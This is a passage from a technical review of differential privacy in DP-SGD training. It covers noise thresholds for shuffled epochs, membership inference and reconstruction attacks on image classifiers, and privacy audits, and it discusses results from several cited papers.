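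If 1/σ is at least √(2 ln M), the attack therefore catches at least half the members with few false alarms. Putting its two error rates into the formula for κ gives the theorem:

$$\sigma\ge\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\ln M}}\qquad\text{or}\qquad \kappa\ge\frac{1}{\sqrt8}\left(1-\frac{1}{\sqrt{4\pi\ln M}}\right).$$

(The proof has a further correction, which is below 0.1% for M = 390.)

CIFAR-10 splits into 390 full batches of 128, which puts the threshold at σ = 0.29. At or below that noise level, κ is at least 0.31, so the best attack is right at least 72% of the time. At the threshold, an attacker who knew which step used the record would be right 96% of the time. Hiding the record among 390 steps lowers that accuracy, but not enough to make the epoch private.

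The threshold falls very slowly as M grows because it depends only on the logarithm of M. With batches of 256, the threshold is 0.24 for ImageNet-1k, whose 1.28 million images make about 5,000 steps per epoch, and 0.17 for LAION-5B, a collection of 5.8 billion image-text pairs. Halving the CIFAR-10 threshold would take 390⁴, or 23 billion, steps per epoch.

Poisson sampling doesn't change the threshold, but it weakens the lower bound on κ. With a sampling rate of 1/M, a record misses all M steps with probability (1 − 1/M)^M, which is about 1/e, or 37%. The attacker can learn nothing about the record from those runs. In the other runs, the record is used at least once, and the attack works at least as well as it does against shuffling. The lower bound on κ is therefore multiplied by 1 − 1/e, and at M = 390 the attacker is still right at least 64% of the time.

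This analysis assumes the usual worst-case attacker, and Ertan and van Dijk suggest that their result may be stronger evidence against that assumption than against DP-SGD. But measuring privacy differently would not remove the threshold, because √(2 ln M) is roughly the largest of M standard normal draws.

### How much leaks at the threshold

An attack accuracy of 72% is only slightly above the 69% that corresponds to μ = 1, which Dong and colleagues call borderline. By Ertan and van Dijk's conversion, the theorem's bound on κ rules out only values of ε below about 1.

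Accuracy understates the privacy leak. At M = 390, σ = 0.29 and a 1% false positive rate, the largest-number attack still identifies about 28% of members, compared with 9.2% at μ = 1. With δ as small as 1/N, ε depends on even rarer and more confident identifications.

In a revised version of the paper, Ertan and van Dijk computed ε at the threshold with an accountant that another group built for shuffled training. These values are lower bounds on ε for δ = 1/N.

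| Dataset | Batch size | Steps per epoch | σ at the threshold | ε, 1 epoch | ε, 10 epochs | ε, 25 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 128 | 390 | 0.29 | 19.5 | 103.7 | 219.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,096 | 12 | 0.45 | 11.1 | 53.0 | 106.9 |
| ImageNet-1k | 1,024 | 1,251 | 0.26 | 24.6 | 127.8 | 268.1 |
| ImageNet-21k | 4,096 | 3,466 | 0.25 | 28.8 | 147.9 | 309.1 |

Every configuration they tried came out above 11 after a single epoch. For CIFAR-10 at batch size 128, an upper bound for fixed, unshuffled batches agrees with the lower bound to within 0.01. In terms of ε, then, shuffling gives almost no protection at this noise level. The exact conversion for one unsampled step, with μ = 1/σ = 3.45, also gives 19.5. (This accountant assumes a harsher worst case than the theorem does, in which the other records' gradients can give away which batch holds the target's place.)

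The bell-curve formula for μ greatly overstates the leakage at the threshold, σ = 0.29, although it gave too low a figure at σ = 0.57. At the threshold, e^{1/σ²} equals M², so the formula gives μ ≈ √M for one epoch, or about 20 for M = 390. With μ that large, an attacker would almost never be wrong, but in fact even an attacker who knew the right step would be wrong 4% of the time.

### Accuracy at the threshold

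Ertan and van Dijk then trained image and text models with σ set to the threshold. The table gives their results for ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image network, on CIFAR-10 with shuffled batches. The first figure in each pair is for training without clipping or noise, and the second is for DP-SGD.

| Batch size | σ | σ/B | Accuracy, 10 epochs | Accuracy, 25 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.29 | 0.0023 | 80.1% → 40.4% | 82.2% → 43.4% |
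| 256 | 0.31 | 0.0012 | 68.6% → 50.0% | 78.7% → 41.7% |
| 512 | 0.33 | 0.00065 | 70.5% → 59.8% | 79.5% → 61.9% |
| 1,024 | 0.36 | 0.00035 | 60.4% → 56.7% | 77.9% → 67.0% |
| 2,048 | 0.40 | 0.00019 | 53.7% → 47.6% | 71.4% → 61.9% |
| 4,096 | 0.45 | 0.00011 | 45.9% → 38.3% | 54.5% → 48.3% |

At batch size 128, ten epochs of DP-SGD reach half the accuracy of ordinary training. Ertan and van Dijk take this as evidence that the threshold noise caps accuracy even with more training.

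I don't think the table supports that.

The noise multiplier rises by more than half from the top row to the bottom, yet the accuracy loss after 25 epochs shrinks from 39 points to 6. This is partly because the baseline gets weaker, since a run with batches of 4,096 makes only 300 updates in 25 epochs. But the accuracy of the models trained with noise also improves at first, from 43% at σ = 0.29 to 67% at σ = 0.36. The noise in the average gradient, σ/B, falls steadily down the table, by a factor of about 20 overall.

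The optimiser settings are another problem. For each training length, Ertan and van Dijk searched for the best settings without noise and then kept them for DP-SGD. The step size multiplies the noise along with the gradient, so one that suits clean gradients can be far too large for noisy ones. Some of their other results look like the effect of too large a step size. On AG News, a set of news articles in four categories where random guessing would score 25%, their largest text model scored 76% after one epoch at batch size 256, 27% after ten and 76% after 25, all at the same σ. A smaller text model, trained for 25 epochs with batches of 1,024, lost no accuracy at σ = 0.32.

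A tuned private run on CIFAR-10 with σ near 3 and B = 4,096 has ten times the noise multiplier of the batch-128 run, but only about a third of the noise in its average gradient. Noise per update cannot be the whole explanation, because the batch-512 run has slightly less of it than the tuned run and still lost 18 points over 25 epochs. The untuned settings probably account for some of that loss, and clipping may too, since the comparison introduces clipping and noise together.

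Ertan and van Dijk are more cautious than their title suggests. They write that their results do not make private learning infeasible in practice, and they were not aiming for peak accuracy in these experiments. Their theorem also covers only one epoch, while the most striking accuracy losses come after ten or 25. At batch size 128, those longer runs have ε above 100, so they lose accuracy without gaining a meaningful privacy guarantee.

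### Noise above the threshold

Noise above the threshold does not guarantee privacy, but the extra noise needed can be modest. Dong and Özgür's Poisson-sampled run with ten passes of 625 steps reaches ε = 3 at σ = 0.609, where the threshold is 0.28. Even for ε = 8, their run with five passes and 391 steps in total needs σ = 0.566, where the threshold is 0.34. A developer who sets σ with a privacy accountant and aims for a single-digit ε will usually clear the threshold without checking it. The theorem matters mainly to people who pick a very small σ by hand and hope that a large number of steps will hide each record.

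*Trade-off Functions for DP-SGD with Subsampling based on Random Allocation* (van Dijk and Ertan, 2026) proves that one epoch can be private under a close relative of shuffling. Each record is assigned to one step per epoch, independently of the other records, so batch sizes vary. The same lower threshold applies, but the proof requires σ to be at least √(3/ln M), about 2.4 times that threshold. At σ = 1, it shows that 1.14 million steps are enough to limit every attack to 50.5% accuracy.

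Most of those steps are needed only because the proof is loose. *Closed-Form Noise Calibration Against Membership Inference for Random-Allocation DP-SGD*, by the same two researchers, gives a formula for attack accuracy that yields the same limit with about 4,300 steps.

The dataset size in the earlier result, by contrast, is too small for an image network. Van Dijk and Ertan pair the 1.14 million steps with 11.4 million training examples, which means batches of ten and keeps σ/B at 0.1. That ratio gives 44 times the noise per update of the ResNet-18 run that ended at 40%, so training one would require far larger batches and, with the number of steps fixed, a far larger dataset.

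## Membership inference on CIFAR-10 models trained with little noise

At σ = 0.2, an attacker who sees one unsampled noisy step and knows every other record guesses membership correctly 99% of the time. Attackers who can only query a finished CIFAR-10 classifier trained at that noise level guess, on average, only slightly better than chance. Researchers disagree about whether a developer can rely on attacks being this weak. Much of the disagreement arises because they score attacks differently and test different records.

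### Why average accuracy is a poor score

The simplest attack uses the model's loss on an image, which is large when the model gives the correct label a low probability. Training lowers the loss on the images it uses, so the attacker guesses "member" whenever the loss is below a threshold. Carlini, Chien and colleagues tried this on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 92% test accuracy in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021). They trained the network on half of the 50,000 images and used the other half as non-members. The attack was right 60% of the time.

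The attack still could not identify members reliably. Among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where the attacker should be surest of membership, only 48% were members, because many images are easy enough that a network gives them a low loss whether or not it has trained on them. Among the 1% with the highest loss, the attack correctly labelled every image a non-member, because a network that has fitted its training set rarely does badly on a member. Its 60% accuracy therefore came from recognising non-members, and non-membership is usually less sensitive than membership.

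Carlini and colleagues also compare two hypothetical attackers. The first identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else, while the second has a 50.05% chance of being right about each person. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first is a threat, because it is certain about some people.

They therefore recommend fixing a very low false positive rate, such as 0.1%, and reporting the share of members the attack identifies at that rate. Random guessing would identify 0.1% of members, and the loss attack identifies none. Low false positive rates matter even more when members are rare. If 100 people in a population of 10,000 are in the training set, an attack with a 10% false positive rate wrongly flags 990 people as members. Even if it also identifies all 100 members, more than nine in ten of the people it flags are not in the training set.

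### The likelihood-ratio attack

The loss attack fails because it uses the same threshold for easy and hard images. Carlini and colleagues' likelihood-ratio attack instead estimates how a model would behave on each image with and without training on it.

1. The attacker gathers images similar to the training data and trains many "shadow" models on random subsets, imitating the target model's training. Half of the shadow models train on the image in question and half do not.
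2. For each shadow model, the attacker records the probability p that it gives to the image's correct label, and converts it to log(p/(1 − p)). The raw probabilities bunch up near 0 and 1, but the converted values roughly follow a bell curve.
3. The attacker fits one bell curve to the values from models that trained on the image, with mean $m_{\text{in}}$ and standard deviation $s_{\text{in}}$, and another to the values from models that did not.
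4. The attacker queries the target model on the image and converts its answer in the same way, which gives a number φ.
5. The score is the height of the first curve at φ divided by the height of the second:

$$\Lambda=\frac{\mathcal N(\phi;\,m_{\text{in}},s_{\text{in}}^2)}{\mathcal N(\phi;\,m_{\text{out}},s_{\text{out}}^2)}.$$

A high score means that φ is much more typical of models trained on the image than of models trained without it. The attacker guesses "member" when the score is above a threshold, and raising the threshold lowers the false positive rate.

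With 256 shadow models, the attack identified 8.4% of CIFAR-10 members at a 0.1% false positive rate, compared with 2.2% for the best of eight earlier attacks. Average accuracy rose only from 60.3% for the best earlier attack to 63.8%. Setting a separate threshold for each image raised the share of members identified by the loss attack from 0% to 1.7%, and converting the probabilities and fitting bell curves raised it to 5.6%. The rest of the gain came from also querying the model on mirrored and slightly shifted copies of the image, which the network had been trained on.

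The attacker does not need the target's own data. The attack worked just as well with shadow models trained on separate images from the same source, and almost as well when the attacker guessed the wrong network architecture.

### What clipping does and what noise does

In an appendix, Carlini and colleagues turned the attack on small convolutional networks that they had trained with DP-SGD on CIFAR-10. They varied the noise multiplier σ and the clipping norm C. The models reached these test accuracies:

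| σ | C = 10 | C = 5 | C = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.0% | 78.5% | 61.3% |
| 0.2 | 73.9% | 77.1% | 62.8% |
| 0.8 | 36.9% | 43.3% | 61.3% |

Clipping without noise weakened the attack considerably, even though it gives no differential privacy guarantee. At the larger clipping norms, adding very little noise reduced the attack to chance performance. Carlini and colleagues conclude that such noise is an effective defence against their attack, although the provable ε is very large.

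The table also shows that the accuracy lost to noise in each column closely follows σC, the standard deviation of the noise in the summed gradient, rather than σ alone. Noise causes no loss at σC = 0.2 or 0.8, but accuracy falls by about 1 point at σC = 1, 10 points at 2, 35 at 4 and 47 at 8. This pattern is expected if all the runs used the same step size. A smaller step at C = 10 would probably have recovered some of the lost accuracy without weakening the privacy guarantee, which does not depend on C.

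Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Cascading and Proxy Membership Inference Attacks*, repeated the experiment on ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network, with C = 10 throughout. They also built a stronger attack. It runs the likelihood-ratio attack, then trains new shadow models that include the images that most clearly seem to be members and leave out those that most clearly seem not to be. These models resemble the target more closely, which improves the guesses about the remaining images. The attack repeats this up to ten times. The last two columns give the share of members correctly identified at a 0.1% false positive rate.

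| Training | ε | Model accuracy | Likelihood-ratio attack | Cascading attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 90.1% | 8.45% | 9.71% |
| Clipping only | none | 81.9% | 1.36% | 2.80% |
| σ = 0.2 | over 1,000 | 48.6% | 0.29% | 0.35% |
| σ = 0.5 | 31 | 36.5% | 0.21% | 0.29% |
| σ = 1.0 | 4 | 30.5% | 0.14% | 0.18% |

Clipping alone removes most of the measured leakage but lowers accuracy by 8 points. This is probably because odd or mislabelled images, which a network has to memorise, produce the largest gradients, since the model keeps getting them wrong. Clipping limits how much each of these images can change the model. The cascading attack still identifies 28 times as many members as guessing would, so clipping alone gives incomplete protection.

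Adding noise at σ = 0.2 reduces both attacks' true positive rates to about three times chance. Raising σ from 0.2 to 1 lowers ε from above 1,000 to 4 but barely changes how many members the attacks catch, because they already catch so few. At ε = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵, a run with a Gaussian trade-off curve would allow an attacker to catch about 1.5% of members at this false positive rate, while the cascading attack catches 0.18%. At ε = 31, the guarantee alone rules out almost no level of attack success.

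These runs exaggerate the protection that noise gives. A classifier with 49% accuracy on ten classes has learned much less than one with 82%, so it has less to leak. Carlini and colleagues found a clear trend in models trained without noise, with more accurate models being easier to attack. Du and colleagues also used the clipping norm at which noise did the most damage in the earlier grid. The earlier run with C = 5 and σ = 0.2 is better evidence about low noise, because it kept 77% accuracy, only a point less than with clipping alone.

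Du and colleagues also tested nine attacks that train all their shadow models before the attacker knows which images to check. Their own attack, which uses similar images as stand-ins for the target image, identified the most members, 0.24% at σ = 0.2 and 0.20% at σ = 0.5, compared with 3.29% without DP-SGD. None of the other eight exceeded 0.16%. All nine had an average accuracy between 50% and 52.1%. Five were slightly more accurate at σ = 0.5 than at σ = 0.2, so average accuracy at this level is too coarse to distinguish one noise multiplier from another.

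*Imitative Membership Inference Attack* (2025) also reports that clipping alone cuts both model accuracy and attack success on CIFAR-10. *DIME* (2026) introduces an attack on diffusion models, which generate images, and tests it with four others on models trained on 1,000 photographs of faces. All five attacks fell to near chance at ε = 1, 4 and 10, and the paper calls DP-SGD "an effective, complete defense". But the experiment is weak evidence about low noise, because its models made 500 passes over the data, and keeping ε at 10 or below for that long requires a σ above 1 at ordinary batch sizes.

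### Why so little noise stops these attacks

The 99% attacker and the likelihood-ratio attacker have very different information. The 99% attacker measures the noisy update along the direction of the target's gradient, where the noise at σ = 0.2 has a standard deviation of only a fifth of the clipping norm.

The likelihood-ratio attacker sees only the model's confidence in a label at the end of training. The target image affects this number slightly, but thousands of other images and the noise added during training also affect it. An attack based on this number alone can fail completely even when the parameters, or the sequence of updates, still contain evidence that the image was used in training.

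### Even smaller noise, and larger

Liu, Oya and Kerschbaum (2021), in *Generalization Techniques Empirically Outperform Differential Privacy against Membership Inference*, used much smaller noise multipliers, from 0 to 0.05. They took a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, a large public image collection, and trained it for 15 epochs on 25,000 images from CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. At σ = 0.01, ε was about 186,000, and at σ = 0.05 it was still about 7,000. In that range ε is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the noise, so five times the noise divides ε by about 25. Neither value is a meaningful privacy guarantee, but at σ = 0.01 the loss attack was already wrong more than 40% of the time.

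More noise lowered the attack's success but also the model's accuracy, and stopping training early gave the same protection with less loss of accuracy. For roughly every noisy model in the sweep, some epoch of the run with clipping and no noise was at least as accurate and at least as hard to attack. Liu and colleagues conclude that a developer who has given up on a meaningful ε should not add noise. They got even better results with sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that favours solutions where small changes to the parameters barely raise the loss.

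This is the most direct challenge to low noise as a practical defence, but it depends on average error rates and on simple attacks, including the loss attack, which Carlini and colleagues found could not confidently identify any members. Du and colleagues used stronger attacks and found the opposite. Clipping without noise left 2.80% of members exposed, and adding noise removed most of that exposure. However, their noisy models were much less accurate, and they did not compare them with a clipped model stopped early at the same accuracy, so the two results don't settle whether noise or early stopping protects better.

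Liu and colleagues also looked for outliers, which they define as images that the attack classifies correctly in all ten repetitions of a run. DP-SGD left more outliers among members, and fewer among non-members, than sharpness-aware minimisation did. They call this a serious privacy problem, but it may be an artefact of how they count outliers. The loss attack classifies any easy image as a member, so a member that it classifies correctly all ten times may be easy rather than exposed. A training method that only made the attack classify images as members more often would produce the same shift.

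Their CIFAR-10 result is more encouraging for training with enough noise to give a real guarantee. With the same public pre-training, σ = 0.651 gave ε = 3 and about 86% accuracy, and the attack did no better than chance. A developer who can start from a public model on a task this easy has little reason to accept an ε in the thousands.

An older experiment covers the other end of the range. In *That which we call private* (2019), Erlingsson, Mironov and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a much simpler model than a neural network, on shopping records. They measured the loss attack at a 5% false positive rate, where random guessing would catch 5% of members. Accuracy here means training accuracy as a share of the training accuracy the model reached without privacy.

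| σ | ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ | Relative accuracy | Members caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 136.67 | 0.05 | 1.9% | 5.0% |
| 13.76 | 0.5 | 7.0% | 5.3% |
| 6.99 | 1 | 14% | 5.6% |
| 1.06 | 10 | 71% | 7.8% |
| 0.44 | 100 | 92% | 8.9% |

The attack gains less than 4 points as the noise falls by a factor of 310. More than half of that gain comes between σ = 6.99 and σ = 1.06, where the model also starts to learn. Erlingsson and colleagues convert the last row into a lower limit of 0.05 on the true ε, but their inequality supports a higher limit. Under a guarantee of ε, the true positive rate is at most e^ε times the false positive rate, apart from δ. A true positive rate of 8.9% at a false positive rate of 5% therefore implies an ε of at least ln(8.9/5), or about 0.58. This lower limit is still far below the guarantee of 100.

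### Equal ε, unequal leakage

In earlier work, Bargav Jayaraman and David Evans trained models to the same ε with several accounting methods, then attacked them. The models trained with the more modern methods leaked more. Erlingsson and colleagues wrote their paper to resolve this puzzle, and they found the same pattern. At a stated ε of 10, the attack identified 5.1% of members when they added up the steps' guarantees, 5.6% with a strong composition theorem and 7.8% with Rényi accounting.

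The modern methods needed less noise to reach the same stated ε, but did not themselves make anything less private. The extra noise under the crudest method reduced leakage but left the model nearly useless, with 3% of the non-private accuracy, compared with 71% under Rényi accounting.

Two runs with equal ε can leak different amounts to a real attacker, even when ε was calculated the same way for both. ε does not depend on the clipping norm, yet clipping alone changed the measured leakage more than any later increase in noise did. Early stopping has a similar effect on models trained without noise, even though their formal ε is infinite however long they train.

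### The most exposed images

Almost all the attack rates above are averages over ordinary images. In a training set of 25,000, the cascading attack's 0.35% at σ = 0.2 means that it catches about 60 more members than guessing would. Every member could be very slightly exposed, or an attacker could identify the same 60 every time.

*Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) describes a hypothetical "defence" that publishes whether one particular person was in the training set and reveals nothing about anyone else. That person has no privacy, but on a large enough dataset the defence still passes every test that measures average privacy.

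In real networks, too, some images are much more exposed than others. Aerni and colleagues analysed 20,000 ordinary CIFAR-10 models, each trained on a random half of the data, and measured the likelihood-ratio attack's success separately for every image. At a 0.1% false positive rate, the attack identified about 4% of members on average, but it identified the most exposed image 99.9% of the time. The most exposed images were mislabelled, such as people labelled "truck", or ambiguous or atypical, such as a ship on land.

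Most developers cannot train 20,000 models, especially with DP-SGD, so Aerni and colleagues propose using just 64. They add 500 "canaries", images with random wrong labels, and include each one in the training data of a random half of the models. Other images don't help a network predict a random label, so it can fit a canary only by memorising it. Attack success on the canaries closely matched that on the most exposed real image. Averaging attack success over the 500 most exposed real images would have given only 63%, because exposure drops quickly down the list.

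They then used canaries to test five defences with no privacy guarantee. One randomises the confidence scores that the model outputs, and another trains the final model only on synthetic images. For comparison, they tuned DP-SGD for high accuracy and low measured leakage, ignoring ε. All six defences reached at least 88% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The first five leaked about ten times as much as their original evaluations had suggested, and DP-SGD leaked less than any of them.

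This paper undermines any claim of safety based on average attack rates, and most of the CIFAR-10 evidence for low noise relies on those averages. But the 99.9% figure comes from models with no defence, and when Aerni and colleagues tested DP-SGD on worst-case images, it protected them better than five alternatives did. Their result is the best evidence for low noise as a practical defence, because the comparison was fair and the models had useful accuracy. It doesn't show that nobody is exposed. The formal privacy guarantee is also empty with so little noise, because Aerni and colleagues note that getting past 91% accuracy currently takes settings with ε above 10⁸.

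Membership inference attacks that target a single mislabelled image have done poorly against models trained with properly calibrated noise. In *Closed-Form Noise Calibration Against Membership Inference for Random-Allocation DP-SGD*, one such attack on ResNet-18 was right in 154 of 300 cases.

### Stronger attackers

A privacy audit uses attacks to estimate how much a training procedure leaks. The auditor trains many models, some with a chosen record and some without, and counts how often an attack tells them apart. If the attack flags far more members than non-members, ε cannot be small, so its false-positive and false-negative rates give a lower limit on ε. The privacy accountant gives an upper limit, and the true leakage lies between the two.

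Nasr, Song and colleagues (2021) audited DP-SGD in *Adversary Instantiation* using six attackers, each more powerful than the one before. The table gives one reported result for each attacker. Datasets and privacy guarantees vary between rows, so the last column is only a rough comparison.

| What the attacker can do | Guaranteed ε | Measured ε | Share of the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query the final model about an ordinary image | 4 | 0.31 | 8% |
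| Plant an example designed to be easy to detect | various | – | roughly 10% |
| Also see every intermediate model | 2 | 0.25 | 13% |
| Also change the planted example during training | 2 | 0.37 | 19% |
| Insert a gradient directly | 1 | 0.3 | 30% |
| Also design the entire dataset and set the step size to zero | 4 | 3.6 | 90% |

The last attacker fills the dataset with examples that the initial model already labels perfectly, so they produce no gradient. The step size is zero, so the model never changes and these examples never begin to produce one. Apart from the noise, each update then contains only the inserted gradient, which is almost exactly the situation that the guarantee assumes. No real developer would train this way, but Nasr and colleagues included the case to check whether an attack could reach the theoretical limit, and this one came very close.

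In 1,000 trials on CIFAR-10, the weakest attacker had a true positive rate of 1.7% and a false positive rate of 0.2%. The ratio of these rates, 8.5, would imply an ε of about 2.1 if both rates were exact. Using the 95% confidence limits lowers this to 0.31, because there were only two false positives and the actual rate could easily be higher. Much of the gap between 0.31 and 4 therefore reflects the small number of trials rather than demonstrated protection.

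Even an attacker who won all 1,000 trials would show only that ε is at least 5.6. An audit of this size can therefore expose a false claim of ε = 1, but it cannot distinguish an ε of 10 from one of 186,000. Later methods need fewer training runs because they plant many canaries at once. Aerni and colleagues describe one, by Thomas Steinke and others, that audits a procedure with a single training run.

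Comparing the rows shows that seeing every intermediate model helped the attacker only slightly more than seeing the final one, although privacy accounting assumes that the attacker sees them all. Control over the gradient helped more. In federated learning, phones or hospitals compute gradients on their own data and send them to a central server, so participants can have that control, and they also receive the intermediate models. Nasr and colleagues warn that it is unsafe in that setting to hope for more privacy than ε guarantees.

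Low noise is much easier to justify when one organisation trains on data it has vetted and outsiders can only query the finished model. In that setting, every published attack reveals much less than the guarantee allows, and the developer can plant canaries to test the privacy of the most vulnerable records. The remaining risk is that attacks will improve. The likelihood-ratio attack identified almost four times as many CIFAR-10 members as the best earlier method, and a developer who has published a model's parameters cannot take them back when a better attack appears.

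## Reconstructing training images at different noise levels

A membership attack only has to determine whether a record was in the training set, which is one bit of information. A reconstruction attack has to recover the record itself, and an uncompressed CIFAR-10 image takes up 24,576 bits. Noise that is too weak to hide membership may therefore still hide nearly all of an image's content. Sometimes only the content needs protection. On a social network, for example, everyone can see who has an account, but privately shared photographs are sensitive.

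*Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* (Balle, Cherubin and Hayes, 2022) studies an "informed" attacker who, as usual, knows every training record except one, but sees only the finished model's parameters. The attacker trains thousands of imitation models, each on the known records plus a different image, and then trains another network to reconstruct the added image from a model's parameters. That network produced recognisable copies of the missing images from ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers.

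Noise that hides membership also prevents accurate reconstruction, but preventing reconstruction alone can take less noise. Balle and colleagues found that their reconstruction attack failed even at values of ε far too large to prevent membership inference.

### The best possible guess from a shortlist

The failure of one attack is little evidence that better ones would fail. Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle (2023), in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD*, derived a limit on the success of any reconstruction attack. Their attacker also sees all the noisy updates and has narrowed the target down to n equally likely candidates. For example, if the attacker is trying to recover the four digits on a number plate in a photograph, n is 10,000.

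Suppose first that the model never trained on the target. Its updates then carry no information about the target, so the attacker picks the right candidate with probability 1/n. Picking a candidate therefore works as a membership test with a false positive rate of 1/n, and the trade-off curve f limits how often such a test can succeed when the target was in the training set. The chance of a correct reconstruction is at most 1 − f(1/n). If every record takes part in all T steps, this equals

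$$\Phi\!\Big(\Phi^{-1}(1/n)+\frac{\sqrt T}{\sigma}\Big).$$

The formula gives these limits for a single unsampled step:

| σ | 10 candidates | 100 candidates | 10,000 candidates | 1 million candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 99.7% | 95% | 61% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 76% | 37% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 39% | 9.2% | 0.3% | 0.009% |
| 2 | 22% | 3.4% | 0.06% | 0.001% |

At a noise multiplier of σ = 0.5, the best membership attack is right 84% of the time, but no attacker can reconstruct the number plate correctly more than 4.3% of the time.

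The noise required falls only slowly as the number of candidates grows. Limiting the attacker to a 50% success rate requires σ = 0.78 with ten candidates, 0.43 with 100, 0.27 with 10,000 and 0.21 with a million. For a large number of candidates n, the required σ is roughly 1/√(2 ln n). Hayes and colleagues put the chance of blindly guessing every colour value in a CIFAR-10 image, to within 32 levels out of 255, at about 3 × 10⁻¹⁸⁵⁰. Against an attacker who knows this little, σ = 0.011 would be enough for one step, or 0.11 for 100 steps. The case for low noise therefore depends heavily on attackers knowing little beforehand.

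### Attacks that come close to the limit

To test the limit, Hayes and colleagues built an attack that uses the shortlist. It subtracts the known records' gradients from each noisy update and measures how closely each candidate's clipped gradient aligns with the remainder. It then picks the candidate with the highest total alignment over the run.

They tested it on a network pretrained on ImageNet, after retraining its last layer on 500 CIFAR-10 images. Each of the 100 training steps used all 500 images. The shortlist had ten candidates, so random guessing would succeed 10% of the time. The σ values and limits below come from the formulas for steps without subsampling.

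| ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ | σ | Test accuracy | Limit on reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37 | 61.9% | 16% |
| 10 | 5 | 89.1% | 76% |
| 100 | 0.95 | 91.3% | nearly 100% |

The attack came very close to the limit at all three values of ε. Without privacy the model reached 93.9%.

Attackers who know less do much worse. When Hayes and colleagues left out the subtraction step in a test on MNIST, the attack failed completely with 128 other records in the training set. They also tested an attacker with no shortlist, who searches for an image whose gradients match the updates. On CIFAR-10, this attack began to work well between ε = 1,000 and ε = 10,000, which for 100 unsampled steps means σ between about 0.25 and 0.07. On MNIST, whose images are simpler, it began to work between ε = 100 and ε = 1,000.

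Runs with the same ε can also carry different reconstruction risks, and the run with more noise can be the more exposed. Hayes and colleagues trained MNIST models for 100 steps at ε = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵, adjusting σ for each sampling rate q. At q = 0.99, which needs σ of about 11, the limit on the attack's success rate with ten candidates was 35%, and the attack succeeded 32% of the time. At q = 0.01, which needs σ of about 0.6, the limit was 20% and the attack succeeded 15% of the time.

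At low noise, ε depends largely on a few rare steps. Those steps hardly affect the success of an attacker choosing among ten candidates, because that success depends on what usually happens. At q = 0.99, each image takes part in nearly every step, and the attacker learns a little from each one.

### The information charge per step

Measuring whether an attacker can pick the right answer from a shortlist suits a number plate, but a blurred copy of a face can do harm without exactly matching any candidate. *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in Private (Deep) Learning* (2022) instead gives lower bounds on the average error of a reconstruction. These bounds are informative mainly for unbiased attackers, who have no prior expectations. Real attackers do have them, according to the paper's discussion. For instance, they know that neighbouring pixels tend to look alike.

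Bourne and Allison (2026), in *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features*, derived a floor on the average error that holds even for the usual worst-case attacker who also knows the distribution of images in the population. They first limit how many bits training can reveal about a record. The charge for one step is

$$K(q,\sigma)=\mathbb E_{z\sim P}\!\left[\ln\frac{P(z)}{Q(z)}\right],\qquad P=(1-q)\,\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2)+q\,\mathcal N(1,\sigma^2),\quad Q=\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2).$$

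This is the average privacy loss of a step when the record is in the dataset. The charges add up over the run, and dividing the total by ln 2 converts it to bits:

$$\gamma=\frac{1}{\ln 2}\sum_{t=1}^{T}K(q_t,\sigma_t).$$

The network's architecture, parameter count and clipping norm don't affect γ. Without sampling, γ is exactly 0.72T/σ², so it is 0.72 bits for one step at σ = 1 and 72 bits for one step at σ = 0.1. With sampling, 0.72μ² is a good estimate of γ when σ is above about 1, where μ comes from the bell-curve formula. At lower σ, the estimate is too high. For one CIFAR-10 run at σ = 0.63, it is 19 bits, while the exact value is 13.3.

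The number of bits an attacker learns about an image limits how accurately they can reconstruct it, but the limit also depends on how varied the images are. If all the photographs in a population look alike, an attacker can produce a good copy without seeing the model. Bourne and Allison therefore use the reconstruction ratio ρ, the attacker's root-mean-square error divided by the error from always guessing the population's average image. A ratio of 1 means the attacker did no better than that guess, and 0 means a perfect copy. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, guessing the average image gives an error of about 69 levels out of 255 per colour value, so a ratio of 0.5 still leaves an error of about 35 levels.

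The floor combines γ with the entropy of the images, which measures how unpredictable they are. Nobody can estimate the entropy of a whole image reliably from a few tens of thousands of examples, so Bourne and Allison rotate the pixel values and cut them into blocks of at most 32 numbers. For blocks of k numbers, the floor is

$$\rho^2\;\ge\;\frac{k}{2\pi e V}\,2^{\,2(h-\gamma)/k}-\nu^2,$$

where V is the total variance of the images and h is the average entropy of a block. Pixel values are whole numbers, and this kind of entropy needs a continuous quantity, so the calculation adds artificial noise of relative size ν² and subtracts it again at the end. Training does not involve that noise. The estimate of h is a cautious one that holds with 95% confidence.

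### Floors and accuracy on four datasets

Bourne and Allison computed the floor for MNIST, CIFAR-10, CelebA and ImageNette, a small subset of ImageNet. They then trained a classifier under each setting for 100 epochs with batches of 1,024. The CelebA classifier predicted whether a face was labeled male. Each cell gives σ, the floor on the reconstruction ratio and the test accuracy.

| ε | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CelebA | ImageNette |
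|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.57 / 0.91 / 31% | 5.84 / 0.89 / 19% | 5.84 / 0.89 / 92.3% | 10.97 / 0.87 / 12% |
| 2 | 3.03 / 0.89 / 87% | 3.17 / 0.87 / 37% | 3.17 / 0.86 / 94.6% | 5.94 / 0.85 / 24% |
| 4 | 1.74 / 0.85 / 95% | 1.82 / 0.82 / 56% | 1.82 / 0.81 / 95.4% | 3.31 / 0.80 / 44% |
| 8 | 1.11 / 0.75 / 97% | 1.15 / 0.71 / 66% | 1.15 / 0.70 / 95.7% | 1.95 / 0.68 / 60% |
| 16 | 0.80 / 0.56 / 97% | 0.82 / 0.52 / 70% | 0.82 / 0.51 / 96.1% | 1.24 / 0.45 / 66% |
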